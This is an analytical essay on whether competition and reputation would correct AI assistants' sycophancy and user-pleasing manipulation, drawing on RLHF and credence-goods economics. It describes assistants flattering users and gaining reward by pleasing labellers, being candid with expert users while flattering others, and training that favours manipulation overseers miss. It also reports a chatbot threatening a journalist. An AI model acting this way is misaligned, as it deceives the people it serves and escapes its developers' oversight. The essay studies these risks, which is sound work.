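# Why Market Correction May Miss AI Manipulation That Pleases Users

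## Why would a market fix some defects in an AI assistant and miss others?

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions, write text and code, and give advice in ordinary language. Companies charge for them by subscription or by usage, and an unhappy customer can usually switch to another within minutes, so many people expect competition to fix their faults. Market correction happens when a company fixes a fault because customers leave, complain or pay less, or because it fears they will. This plainly works for some faults, but it is much less clear whether it works for faults that customers enjoy. Two small cases show why.

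A shop owner asks an assistant for a script that updates the stock list every night. The script crashes the first time it runs. The owner pastes the error message back into the chat and, when the revised script crashes too, tries a competitor's product.

A month later the same owner describes a plan for a second shop. The plan is weak because the new shop would need about twice the sales of the first just to cover the rent. The assistant calls the plan bold and well timed, answers each of the owner's doubts with a fluent argument for going ahead, and drafts a letter to the landlord. The owner is grateful, rates the conversation highly and invests the family's savings.

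The crash is a visible defect, a fault that the user notices and can trace to the product. The praise is user-pleasing manipulation, which is influence on a user's beliefs, choices or feedback that leaves them satisfied but that they would object to if they understood it. Ordinary training can produce such manipulation without anyone intending it.

### Training on approval

A company first trains a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The network then knows a great deal but does not reliably answer questions, so the company trains it further using reinforcement learning from human feedback. *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (Haydn Belfield, 2023) briefly describes this stage. Paid labellers write example answers for the network to copy, and they also compare pairs of its answers and mark which is better. From many such rankings the company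 builds a second network, the reward model, which predicts what a labeller would prefer. Its output is the reward signal, the score that training uses to make some responses more likely and others less likely.

The usual method gives each answer a reward r and models the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Training picks the rewards that best fit the recorded choices. If labellers choose a flattering answer over a blunt one 60 percent of the time, the flattering answer gets about 0.4 more reward (the natural logarithm of 60/40), and the next round of training pushes the assistant towards it. The formula does not distinguish between labellers choosing an answer because it was better and choosing it because it felt better.

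Other training signals can counteract this. Belfield describes an automated classifier that OpenAI used to grade answers against written rules, and for code a company can run the program and reward the model if it works, but advice has no such test. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) describes an imaginary company that trains a model to give business advice, among many other tasks. The company rewards the model based on both how promising its ideas sound to evaluators and how well things go when people act on them. If the advice is about opening a second shop, evaluators can judge how it sounds immediately, but the outcome won't be known for a year or more, and the company that trained the assistant will probably never hear of it.

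Companies can also feed public ratings into the reward signal, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users. Before a wide release, they often run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get a new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of other users. Because the users are chosen randomly, a difference too large to be chance must come from the new version. A common measure is engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product, based on time spent, messages or return visits. An A/B test can give strong evidence that people return more often to the new version, but it doesn't show whether they return because it helps them or because it tells them they are right.

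### Persuasion, sycophancy and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does, and it isn't wrong in itself. An assistant that works through the rent and margins with a shop owner and talks them out of opening a second shop has persuaded the owner and helped them.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts warrant. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares it with related ideas in research on communication. Deception plants a false belief, and a hallucination is an answer with no basis in reality or in the available data. A sycophantic answer may contain no falsehood, since the assistant can list the real strengths of the shop owner's plan and leave out the rent. Du and colleagues also stress that human flatterers want something from the person they flatter, whereas a language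 model's agreeableness emerges from its training data, design and the objective its makers chose. This is a good reason to define manipulation without reference to intent, because a definition that required a scheming assistant or company would leave out the shop owner's case, where the damage is the same as if it were intended.

Sycophancy can be manipulative but need not be. A runner who asks for a pep talk the night before a marathon gets more praise than the facts support, but knows it and does not mind, whereas the shop owner would. Manipulation can also occur without sycophancy, as when an assistant uses a cleverly chosen comparison to steer a buyer to the more expensive of two products without complimenting the buyer. The test that separates the two is whether the user would object on understanding what had happened. It is the right test for the purpose but is awkward to apply, because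 it depends on a reaction that usually never happens, so neither a company nor a researcher can find the answer in a chat log.

### The five links of market correction

For customers' displeasure to remove a fault, five things have to happen in order.

| Link | The script that crashes | The praise for the weak plan |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices a fault | An error message appears within seconds | The answer reads as good advice |
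| The user traces it to the product | The message points to a line that the assistant wrote | If the shop fails, the owner can blame the street, the economy or bad luck |
| The user complains or leaves | The owner reports the error or tries a rival | The owner gives a high rating and returns |
| The company sees this in its figures | Ratings and repeat use fall | Ratings and repeat use rise |
| The repair removes the cause | Engineers reward code that passes tests | Engineers penalise the flattery that they can recognise |

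If each of the five links passes on nine in ten of the faults that reach it, the chain corrects about 59 percent of all faults. If users notice only one fault in fifty and the other links stay the same, it corrects 1.3 percent, and better complaint handling won't raise that figure much. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a company can be excellent at responding to customers and still leave a whole class of faults uncorrected.

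A defect that users didn't notice would leave the company's figures unchanged, but flattering users about their plans improves figures such as user ratings. A manager who reads those figures in good faith therefore has a reason to release the flattering version to everyone. The same ratings may then be used in the next round of training.

Even if the company learns of the problem, Cotra doubts that the obvious repairs would fix the cause. If the company hires more thoughtful evaluators, the highest reward still goes to whatever pleases them, including answers that mislead them. If it penalises the bad answers it finds, training favours bad answers it would miss. Cotra infers this from how reward works and offers no experiment to support it. The argument need not hold in every case, since a company that could recognise flattery nearly all the time would remove nearly all of it.

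Whether a market fixes a defect depends on whether the person who pays can see it, more than on whether it is in code or advice. A script that works perfectly but stores customers' passwords without protection will please a shop owner for years. If the assistant gives the owner the wrong date for a tax deadline, the owner will discover the error and resent it.

A third party, meaning anyone other than the user and the company, might notice an assistant's flattery. This could be a relative, clinician, journalist, researcher or regulator. But Du and colleagues note that an assistant's flattery normally happens in private between one person and a machine, which makes it less likely that anyone else will see it. When an employee flatters a manager in a meeting, by contrast, colleagues are watching and may mock the employee.

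### The argument that companies will suppress manipulation

Those who trust the market can accept most of this and still argue that fear of exposure would lead a sensible company to look for manipulation without waiting for complaints. It sells to banks, hospitals and software firms that must be able to rely on the product, and its rivals would gladly publicise its failures. One proven case of an assistant manipulating customers out of their savings could cost the company more than it would earn from years of slightly better retention.

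Belfield uses several examples to make the commercial case for safety. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release in 2016 because it was posting racist messages. Meta took down Galactica, a language model that invented academic papers, after three days in November 2022. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist and then threatened him, the company cut the length of conversations. OpenAI, by contrast, spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Belfield attributes much of ChatGPT's success to OpenAI never having to take it down.

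Every one of those failures was spectacularly visible, so they are weak evidence about an assistant that pleases people. Another detail in the same article supports the argument better. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 40 percent more likely than its predecessor to give factual answers on the company's internal evaluations. Users often cannot tell a false answer from a true one, yet the company measured and improved accuracy, so a firm can evidently work on a quality that its customers judge poorly. But customers say they want accuracy, and greater accuracy does not obviously make them enjoy the product less.

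Leopold Aschenbrenner took a harder line in *Want to win the AGI race?*, also from 2023. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas.) He argues that a company's ability to align its systems, or make them do what people intend, may become the main limit on what it can release. Nobody, he argues, will let a company deploy a model throughout the economy if it can't ensure that the model obeys the law. Customers play a fairly small part in his argument. He expects clumsy but intense pressure from the press, employees, boards and governments. He also writes, "If you can't detect bad behavior, you can't prevent it," a point the opposing side could use too.

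*AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the most general version of the argument. Companies that fail to give customers what they want lose to companies that do. Markets and regulation already shape products such as GPT-4, and the essay argues that there is no reason for this to stop as AI improves. It concedes that the high cost of training may leave few competitors, which would weaken the pressure on each company. The larger problem is that customers can want more than one thing. The shop owner wanted encouragement during the conversation and a business that was still solvent a year later, and competing companies respond most quickly to the wish that shows up first, which here is encouragement.

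Some optimism about AI safety relies on researchers, more than markets, to correct problems. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, reports that Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, put the chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention at 90 percent, largely because development would be gradual and researchers would correct problems as they came up. Shah later became head of AGI safety at Google DeepMind and, in an interview that Wiblin recorded in December 2025, still expected to see problems coming. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* applies a similar idea to the company's products, which it proposes to release step by step while learning from their use in the world. This optimism depends on problems becoming visible. Developers can easily learn about crashes from real-world use, but they may draw the wrong lesson about flattery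 because it pleases users.

### The argument that satisfaction hides manipulation

The opposing position goes back at least to March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) separates goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but there is no quick way to measure success at helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice. Christiano draws the same contrast between persuading someone and helping them find out what is true, and between reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge. Machine learning is trial and error on a vast scale, so it speeds up progress on the goals that are easy to measure.

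Christiano applies this to business, writing that companies will deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, and that "eventually this mostly means manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft." Before then, Christiano expects people to cope for a while by recognising each problem, choosing better measures and imposing ad hoc restrictions, until the system grows too complicated for people to supervise. Early successful corrections are therefore consistent with both this prediction and the optimists' one, which makes the long-run claim hard to test now. Christiano also presents the scenario as what happens if alignment fails, not as a forecast that it will. One commenter beneath the essay expected the problem to be "solved by default", because people would use capable AI to improve their own reasoning.

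Cotra's thought experiment brings the argument closer to the products companies sell. The company removes faults that would make its model unsellable, such as prejudiced speech or deleting a customer's entire codebase. Faults that help sales remain, so the model still gains reward by telling people what they want to hear, much as a charming barista earns larger tips.

Two features of the essay limit its support for this position. First, it is about the risk that AI systems seize power, and it treats everyday flattery as a fairly minor harm, like those that consultants and advertisers already do. Second, Cotra lists the promotion of addictive behaviour among the faults that companies would eliminate, although addicted users seldom cancel. Cotra reasons that people can understand addiction and test for it. If so, companies might eliminate much flattery too, provided that someone inside the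 company has the job of testing for it and the authority to act on the results even when doing so lowers engagement.

By then, several writers had taken positions between these two. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch argues that commercial incentives for robustness, meaning systems that keep working when conditions change, are so strong that the topic will never lack researchers. But he distinguishes consumer demand from what he calls governance demand, the social and political pressure for technology to have or avoid effects on society at large. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, Shah agreed that companies would certainly train on human preferences, but was much less sure that they would notice hidden failures without teams dedicated to finding them. A commenter on the LessWrong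 copy of *Want to win the AGI race?* replied to both Aschenbrenner and Belfield that a company must solve some safety problems to sell its product, but that the market gives it no reason to solve others.

Everyone in this debate expects the crashing script to get fixed. They disagree about whether a company that sees only satisfied customers will fear exposure enough to look for manipulation that pleases them. That depends on how often such manipulation is exposed and how much exposure hurts the company.

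## When does a firm's reputation keep it honest?

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) give a standard economic account of how the threat of exposure disciplines firms. They ask when a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces, if its managers care only about money and its customers cannot judge the product before buying it. Such a firm can charge the price of a good product and deliver a poor one only once, because by the next period every customer has heard about it and nobody will buy from the firm again unless they can check the goods first.

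Even this is not always enough. In a textbook competitive market, the price just covers the cost of production, so an honest firm has no future profit to lose and does better by cheating. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for anything above the minimum quality. To keep the firm honest, the price must exceed the cost by enough that continued honest trade is worth more than the profit from cheating. In Klein and Leffler's model, this holds if one period's profit from cheating is less than (1 + i)/i times the profit from a period of honest trade, where i is the interest rate. At 5 percent interest, that multiple is 21.

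Klein and Leffler credit the basic idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metal. They add that advertising and other unrecoverable spending encourage honesty, because the firm loses the value of that spending if customers leave. By this reasoning, an AI company with high margins and an expensive brand has more to lose than a start-up that resells someone else's model at cost.

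In a footnote, Klein and Leffler relax the optimistic assumption that every customer hears of the cheating. If customers forget, or talk to each other little, or if uninformed newcomers keep arriving, cheating becomes more profitable and a firm needs a higher margin to stay honest. They expect large firms to do somewhat better, because a customer's friends and family are more likely to have bought from the same firm, though friends can only pass on faults they have noticed.

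### What customers can find out

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before they pay, but they can judge experience goods, such as wine, only by using them. Klein and Leffler's theory is about experience goods. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose buyers cannot tell whether they got what they needed even after using them.

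Car repair is the usual example. If a car needs a small adjustment and the mechanic replaces the engine, the car runs either way and the owner never learns that the new engine was unnecessary. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Department of Transportation survey's estimate that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. The paper also lists taxi rides in a strange city and medical care, where the seller both diagnoses the problem and profits from treating it.

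An AI assistant sells all three kinds of good under one subscription.

| Task | What the user can check | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording an email | The user reads the new wording before sending it | Search |
| Writing a script for the stock list | The script runs or crashes | Experience |
| Giving the date of a tax deadline | A wrong date brings a penalty notice months later | Experience, after a delay |
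| Translating into a language the user cannot read | The recipient may or may not seem puzzled | Mostly credence |
| Summarising a long contract | Only someone who reads the contract can see what is missing | Credence for most users |
| Advising on a second shop | The user sees one outcome, which could have many causes | Credence |
| Judging who was right in a family quarrel | No later event settles it | Credence |

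The classification depends on the user as well as the task. A contract lawyer can check the summary in a few minutes, just as a patient with medical training can question a diagnosis. Other users may be unable to tell a bad summary from a good one for years. User-pleasing manipulation is most dangerous in the last few rows, where the user has nothing to check a pleasant answer against.

### How rare can detection be?

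To see how a firm might weigh a small chance of exposure, suppose it earns a normal profit p each period, plus g in any period when it cheats. The discount factor r is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth to the firm today. Each period it cheats, customers find out with probability d, the detection rate. If they do, the cheating stops and the firm permanently loses a share L of its normal profit.

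One period of cheating brings in g now. It also creates a probability d of losing L × p in every later period, and that stream of losses is worth r × L × p/(1 − r) today. Honesty pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

d × r × L × p/(1 − r) ≥ g, which rearranges to d × L ≥ g(1 − r)/(r × p).

The condition is the same whether a firm plans to cheat once or keep cheating until customers find out, because each additional period of cheating involves the same trade-off.

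If normal profit is 10, the gain from cheating is 2 and the discount factor is 0.95, the right-hand side is about 0.0105. If every customer would leave on discovering the truth (L = 1), a detection rate of about 1 percent per period keeps the firm honest. If the periods are years, the firm could expect to cheat for most of a century before anyone found out, but cheating would still be unwise because it would risk a stream of profit worth 190 for a gain of 2. A patient firm with a lot to lose therefore needs little monitoring, which is the best argument that AI companies will police themselves even if exposure is rare.

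The required detection rate rises quickly if customers stay after the firm is exposed. If exposure would cost the firm only 5 percent of its profit (L = 0.05), the rate has to be about 21 percent. If the firm is also impatient, with a discount factor of 0.7, the right-hand side rises to about 0.086 and the required rate to 171 percent. Since a probability can't exceed 100 percent, this firm would cheat even if exposure were certain.

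In the illustration, the firm knows it is cheating. A company whose assistant learned to flatter users in training may not know, and the threat of exposure then helps only if it leads the company to investigate. Suppose r is 0.95, L is 0.05 and customers have a 2 percent chance each year of finding out. Each year of flattery then brings in 2 and carries an expected loss of 0.19. A profit-seeking manager who suspected the flattery would have no reason to pay for an investigation, because if it confirmed the suspicion, the company would give up 2 to avoid an expected loss of 0.19.

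### Why a firm would spend its reputation

Financial distress makes a firm value future profit less, because it may not survive to earn it. If a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 has a one-in-four chance of closing each year, its effective discount factor falls to about 0.71, close to the hopeless case above. Managers' short horizons can have the same effect in a healthy company. A product manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's active users, and who expects to change jobs within two years, will care less about the company's reputation in ten years than its shareholders do.

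High switching costs lower L. A user can try a rival assistant in minutes, but leaving is harder if their current one holds two years of conversations and files, or if their employer has built its software around it. High switching costs also reduce the temptation to flatter, since a company gains little by flattering people who would have stayed anyway. It may still gain if flattered users send more paid messages or buy a more expensive subscription.

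The effect of competition is harder to assess. It gives dissatisfied customers alternatives, which raises L. But it also cuts margins, and in Klein and Leffler's model a firm with no margin has no reason to be honest. If competition reduced the normal profit in the illustration from 10 to 2 and left the gain from cheating unchanged, the threshold would rise fivefold, to about 0.053. The gain from cheating could even grow, because a candid assistant may lose customers to a flattering rival.

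Wolitzky (2026) argues in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* that competition can raise quality even when sellers have no reputation. In the model, sellers choose their quality at a fixed price, and each buyer sees only a noisy signal of it. In the best equilibrium for buyers, they choose the seller with the strongest signal, provided it is good enough. A seller who skimps on quality is less likely to send the strongest signal, and this matters more as the number of competitors grows. More sellers therefore raise quality, or at least let buyers safely be less suspicious. But if the signals are too noisy, buyers purchase nothing, however many sellers there are.

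Wolitzky assumes that better quality makes a favourable signal more likely. That assumption is reasonable for an experience good, such as a script that the user can test. But someone who asks for advice about a second shop has to judge the answer by how convincing it sounds, and perhaps by how well it fits what they already believe. If flattery improves that impression while making the advice worse, competition rewards the seller who flatters most, and more competitors make flattery more tempting. Competition could therefore plausibly improve an assistant's code while worsening its advice.

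### What exposure costs

Studies of share prices give some idea of L. When news of wrongdoing breaks, researchers measure how far the firm's value falls beyond what market movements would predict. They subtract fines and other direct costs and attribute the rest to lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers will deal with the firm on worse terms.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, found that American firms caught in accounting fraud lost 38 percent of their market value on average when news of their misconduct came out. About a quarter of that loss came from investors correcting for the inflated accounts, and about 9 percent was expected legal penalties. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation, more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

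British evidence is cleaner but shows much smaller losses. Between 2001 and early 2011, UK financial regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it ended, then announced the offence and the penalty together. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied 40 such announcements, excluding cases where the news had leaked or other news could have moved the price. They estimated the average reputational loss at nearly nine times the fine. In the 26 cases where a firm had wronged its customers or investors, its shares fell by 2.62 percent over three days. In the other 14, where the victims did not trade with the firm, as when a bank failed to guard against money laundering, the shares rose by 0.24 percent, which is indistinguishable from no change.

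Pollution follows the same pattern. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluting firms lost about as much value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss could be attributed to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis for the original period and with newer data, and again found no significant reputational penalty. People evidently punish a firm much less for harming strangers than for harm they might suffer themselves.

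An assistant's users are its company's customers, so proven manipulation of users is the kind of wrong that markets punish. Ten of the 26 British cases concerned the mis-selling of financial products, which is fairly similar to giving bad advice. The people around the user have less protection. If an assistant encourages someone to cut off a brother over a misunderstanding, the brother has no business relationship with the company.

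If exposure permanently cost a firm 2.62 percent of its profit, the patient firm in the illustration would stay honest only if the detection rate were at least about 40 percent. The reputational loss for accounting fraud is about 25 percent of a firm's value, and at that level a detection rate of about 4 percent would be enough. Neither result is a forecast, because the gain of 2 is invented, but the gap between them shows how much depends on whether customers would treat exposed flattery as fraud or as a lapse. Even the lower estimate of L may be too high, because users who liked the praise may not mind when they learn how it came about. But a company that had steered people into losing their savings could face a reaction closer to the one for fraud.

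Armour and colleagues mention a larger study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses, possibly because it included less serious cases. More importantly, every firm in these samples had already come under public suspicion or been caught, usually by someone with the power to demand its records. The studies therefore help estimate L but not d.

### An experiment with expert sellers

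Researchers can rarely add or remove reputation or legal protection in a real market. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, varied both in a laboratory, where 936 students played buyers and sellers for money over 16 rounds. Each group had four buyers and four sellers.

Each round, a buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a serious problem and did not know which. Sellers posted one price for a cheap treatment and another for an expensive one. If the buyer agreed to trade, the seller learned what the problem was, then chose a treatment and which of the two prices to charge. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and cured only minor problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and cured both. The buyer received 10 points for a cure and nothing for a failed treatment, before paying the seller. A buyer or seller who did not trade received 1.6 points.

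The most damaging way to cheat was undertreatment, giving the cheap treatment to someone with a serious problem. Praising a weak business plan is also a kind of undertreatment, since the owner needed careful scrutiny of the rent and got praise, which is easier to supply.

The researchers turned four conditions on or off independently, giving 16 versions of the market. Under liability, the seller had to provide a treatment that worked. Under verifiability, the seller had to charge the price of the treatment actually given. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers and remember their own dealings with each, but not other buyers' dealings. With competition, buyers saw all four sellers' prices and chose among them. Without competition, the computer paired buyers and sellers at random.

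The table shows efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers together achieved. Zero means they did no better than if nobody had traded.

| Rules for sellers | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither liability nor verifiability | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Verifiability only | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
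| Liability only | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Liability raised efficiency in the simplest market from 0.18 to 0.84, far more than any combination of the other conditions did. It did so by making undertreatment impossible, which no real law achieves. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court often cannot tell whether a treatment worked, for example when the complaint is pain. Buyers also paid for the protection through higher prices, which averaged 7.77 points with liability and 7.08 without it in the same market.

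With neither rule in place, buyers traded 63 percent of the time when sellers could build a reputation, up from 45 percent when they couldn't. Sellers overcharged less often, but they still undertreated more than half of the buyers with serious problems. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may even harm customers by making them too trusting.

Competition lowered the average price from 7.08 to 5.35 and drew in more buyers, but the extra trade did not make the market more efficient. Buyers mostly chose the cheapest seller, and sellers with thin margins had a strong incentive to skimp on treatment. When sellers had to charge for the treatment they had provided, competition raised efficiency from 0.16 to 0.34. Reputation and competition together raised it to 0.46 and cut undertreatment from 60 to 36 percent of serious cases. Markets without liability can therefore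 improve, but these still left more than half the possible gains unrealised.

Which row best fits an AI assistant is debatable. Users can read what the assistant has given them, which resembles verifiability. In their 2006 theory, Dulleck and Kerschbamer predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability if customers are alike and get their diagnosis and treatment from the same expert. In that theory, sellers set prices that make both treatments equally profitable, so they have no reason to give the wrong one. A subscriber pays the same for a candid answer as for a flattering one, but flattery earns the company more if it keeps the subscriber paying for longer.

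The experiment was a hard test for reputation in some ways. It ran for 16 rounds with a known end, buyers could not compare notes, and standard theory predicted little effect under most of these rules. But it was lenient in a way that matters more here, because buyers, unlike flattered users, learned their earnings after every round and so knew at once if a seller had undertreated them. In the simplest markets without liability, buyers traded in 57 percent of rounds after a successful treatment and in only 32 percent after a failed one.

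Sellers could still hide their intentions, because the cheap treatment worked for half the buyers. Dulleck and colleagues think this may explain why earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran found much larger benefits from reputation. In those experiments, which used experience goods, buyers detected cheating every time.

Some sellers are honest without an incentive. Even in the simplest market, which had no protection, 27 percent gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. Some people who run AI companies are presumably honest in the same way, but that can only help if they know their product is misleading people.

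### Can discerning customers protect the rest?

Most people who buy a used car know little about engines, but the dealer cannot be sure which customer will bring a mechanic. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* (Rasmusen, 2008) shows that this kind of uncertainty can keep quality high even without repeat business. If some customers can recognise quality, a firm will want to keep their business, and customers who cannot tell the difference get the same good product. Quality can also stay high if everyone spots flaws only some of the time, since the firm does not know who will be alert on a given visit. A third mechanism is a legal penalty that is too small to make fraud unprofitable by itself but can still make it less attractive than selling good quality at a high price.

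In the earlier illustration, a firm earns 10 from each customer if it is honest and 12 from each one it deceives. Suppose discerning customers abandon a deceptive product and bring in nothing. If the firm has to sell everyone the same thing, honesty is at least as profitable as deception once one customer in six is discerning. That threshold may not be hard to reach, since many AI users are programmers, doctors, lawyers and accountants who know their own field well.

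The argument depends on everyone getting the same product, but an assistant writes a fresh answer for each user, whose words reveal a lot about how much they know. Someone who asks for sources and disputes the margins can get a sober analysis of the second shop, while a hopeful beginner gets praise. This can happen without anyone at the company planning it, because training that rewards whatever each kind of user rates highly can teach the assistant to be candid with some users and flatter others. The firm then earns 10 from each discerning customer and 12 from each of the others, so the discerning customers protect only themselves.

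Human experts may already do something similar. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This suggests that having informed patients in the same hospital is not enough to protect the others. It doesn't prove that surgeons recommend less surgery to patients who can question them, because doctors may be healthier or more reluctant to have surgery.

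An assistant that flatters selectively will sometimes flatter discerning customers by mistake, which restores part of the protection for ordinary users. If a third of customers are discerning, then on the same figures selective flattery is profitable unless at least 40 percent of the discerning customers receive it too. A crude system might make that many mistakes. As assistants get better at recognising what each person wants to hear, they will make fewer, and ordinary users will be less able to rely on discerning customers of the same product for protection.

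## Can wanting a reputation for accuracy make a source tell people what they believe?

In the markets described so far, a firm could gain by misleading its customers, for example through a cheaper treatment or a longer subscription, but the value of its reputation discouraged this. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) describes a market in which firms slant their reports towards what customers already believe because they want to be thought accurate. The firms have no other motive, and the customers want only the truth and get no pleasure from being agreed with.

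Customers cannot inspect a source's accuracy, so they have to infer it from the source's reports. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a sceptical reader will reasonably conclude that the paper has poor information or poor judgement. Careless sources contradict the truth more often than careful ones, so readers who are fairly sure they know the truth should expect careless sources to contradict their beliefs more often too.

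### How agreement raises a source's reputation

Suppose a user thinks a claim is 70 percent likely to be true. The source is either always right or right 80 percent of the time, and the user considers these equally likely. The source honestly reports what it finds.

From the user's point of view, a perfect source has a 70 percent chance of calling the claim true. The weaker source calls it true if it is true and the source is right (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56), or if it is false and the source is wrong (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06), for a total of 62 percent. A perfect source is therefore slightly more likely to agree with the user. By Bayes' rule, agreement raises the user's confidence that the source is perfect to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.62), or about 53 percent.

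| What the user has learned | Confidence that the source is perfect |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The source agrees with the user, and the truth stays unknown | 53% |
| The source disagrees, and the truth stays unknown | 44% |
| The source turns out to be right, whether or not it agreed | 56% |
| The source turns out to be wrong | 0% |

If users never learn the truth, a weaker source with unwelcome evidence can raise their confidence in it by nine points by reporting the opposite of what it found. Users who understand this incentive will discount agreement. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's equilibrium, the weaker source misreports just often enough to agree with the user as often as a perfect source would. In this example, it has to raise its rate of agreement from 62 to 70 percent, so it reverses about 21 percent of its unwelcome findings.

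In general, if the user's confidence in the claim is θ and the weaker source's accuracy is π, that share is

(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π).

A source that is right 80 percent of the time reverses 9 percent of its unwelcome findings for a user who is 60 percent sure and 29 percent for one who is 75 percent sure. More accurate sources slant less, so better assistants should have less reason to slant. A source that is right 95 percent of the time reverses only 6 percent of its unwelcome findings for a user who is 70 percent sure.

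In this equilibrium the source gains nothing from slanting, because the user's confidence in it stays at 50 percent whatever it reports. But if users came to expect honesty, the source would gain from slanting again. Because of the slant, a user who follows the weaker source is right about 78 percent of the time instead of 80. Without any source the user would be right 70 percent of the time, so the slant removes about a fifth of the source's benefit. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that if few firms are perfect, forcing firms to be honest can make them better off and customers no worse off.

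A slanted source can still be better than none, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports some evidence of this for AI. In its experiment, a chatbot made participants' behaviour less polarised on average even though it was sycophantic.

People judge evidence by whether it agrees with them. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, whose subjects rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and better done if the results supported their own view. A perfectly rational reader would do something similar, though psychologists often treat it as a bias. Users also rate sycophantic AI answers as higher in quality, which *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) calls paradoxical. It isn't paradoxical in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, but we can't tell from a high rating whether the user enjoyed the agreement or took it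 as a sign of competence.

### When the truth comes out

Verification can make honesty better for a source's reputation than agreeing with the user. Suppose the weaker source shares the user's initial view, then finds evidence against the claim. It now thinks the claim is 37 percent likely to be true. If the truth is certain to be revealed, agreeing with the user gives the source an expected reputation of about 20 points (0.37 × 56), and disagreeing gives it about 35. If the truth is certain to stay hidden, agreeing gives it 53 and disagreeing 44. If the source values every point equally, it does better by being honest once the chance of verification reaches about 38 percent.

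That is far higher than the 1 percent detection rate that could keep a patient firm honest in the repeat-purchase model, where a firm caught cheating could lose a stream of profit many times larger than its gain from cheating. Here, the source gains nine points by agreeing, which is more than half of the 15 points at stake if the truth comes out.

Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant where events soon show whether a report was right, and more on subjects such as foreign wars or tax policy. By the same logic, an assistant has more reason to be frank about a bug in a programmer's function than about who was to blame for a family quarrel.

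Weather forecasts fit the prediction. When forecasters give a 20 percent chance of rain, it rains about 20 percent of the time. But people plan their day around the forecast, so they might insist on accuracy there even if they enjoyed confirmation elsewhere. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore also looked at sport, where people have strong feelings but little depends on the prediction. They compared the picks of *New York Times* sports editors from 1994 to 2000 with the betting odds. The editors picked one local football team, the Giants, more often than average and the other, the Jets, less often, so they did not generally favour New York teams.

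Financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings are more optimistic when earnings are volatile and a slanted forecast is therefore harder to recognise. This evidence fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's model but doesn't rule out other explanations. They acknowledge one, that analysts flatter companies to get information from them.

### When rivals can expose a slant

Competing sources can verify what a source reports. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, one firm gets a story first, and its rivals then learn the truth and publish their own reports. The rivals report honestly to protect their reputations. The more rivals there are, the more likely a customer is to hear a correction, and with enough rivals the first firm stops slanting its reports altogether.

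This fails if one owner controls all the firms and they share a reputation. No firm will contradict another, because that would reveal that the owner's reporting is imperfect, so adding more firms makes no difference. Even with separate owners, extra competitors contribute little information if they all rely on the same sources, as Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) point out in a later essay, *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*. A shop owner who asks another company's assistant about the plan for a second shop gets a useful check only if that assistant is better informed and doesn't also adapt its answer to the shop owner's hopes.

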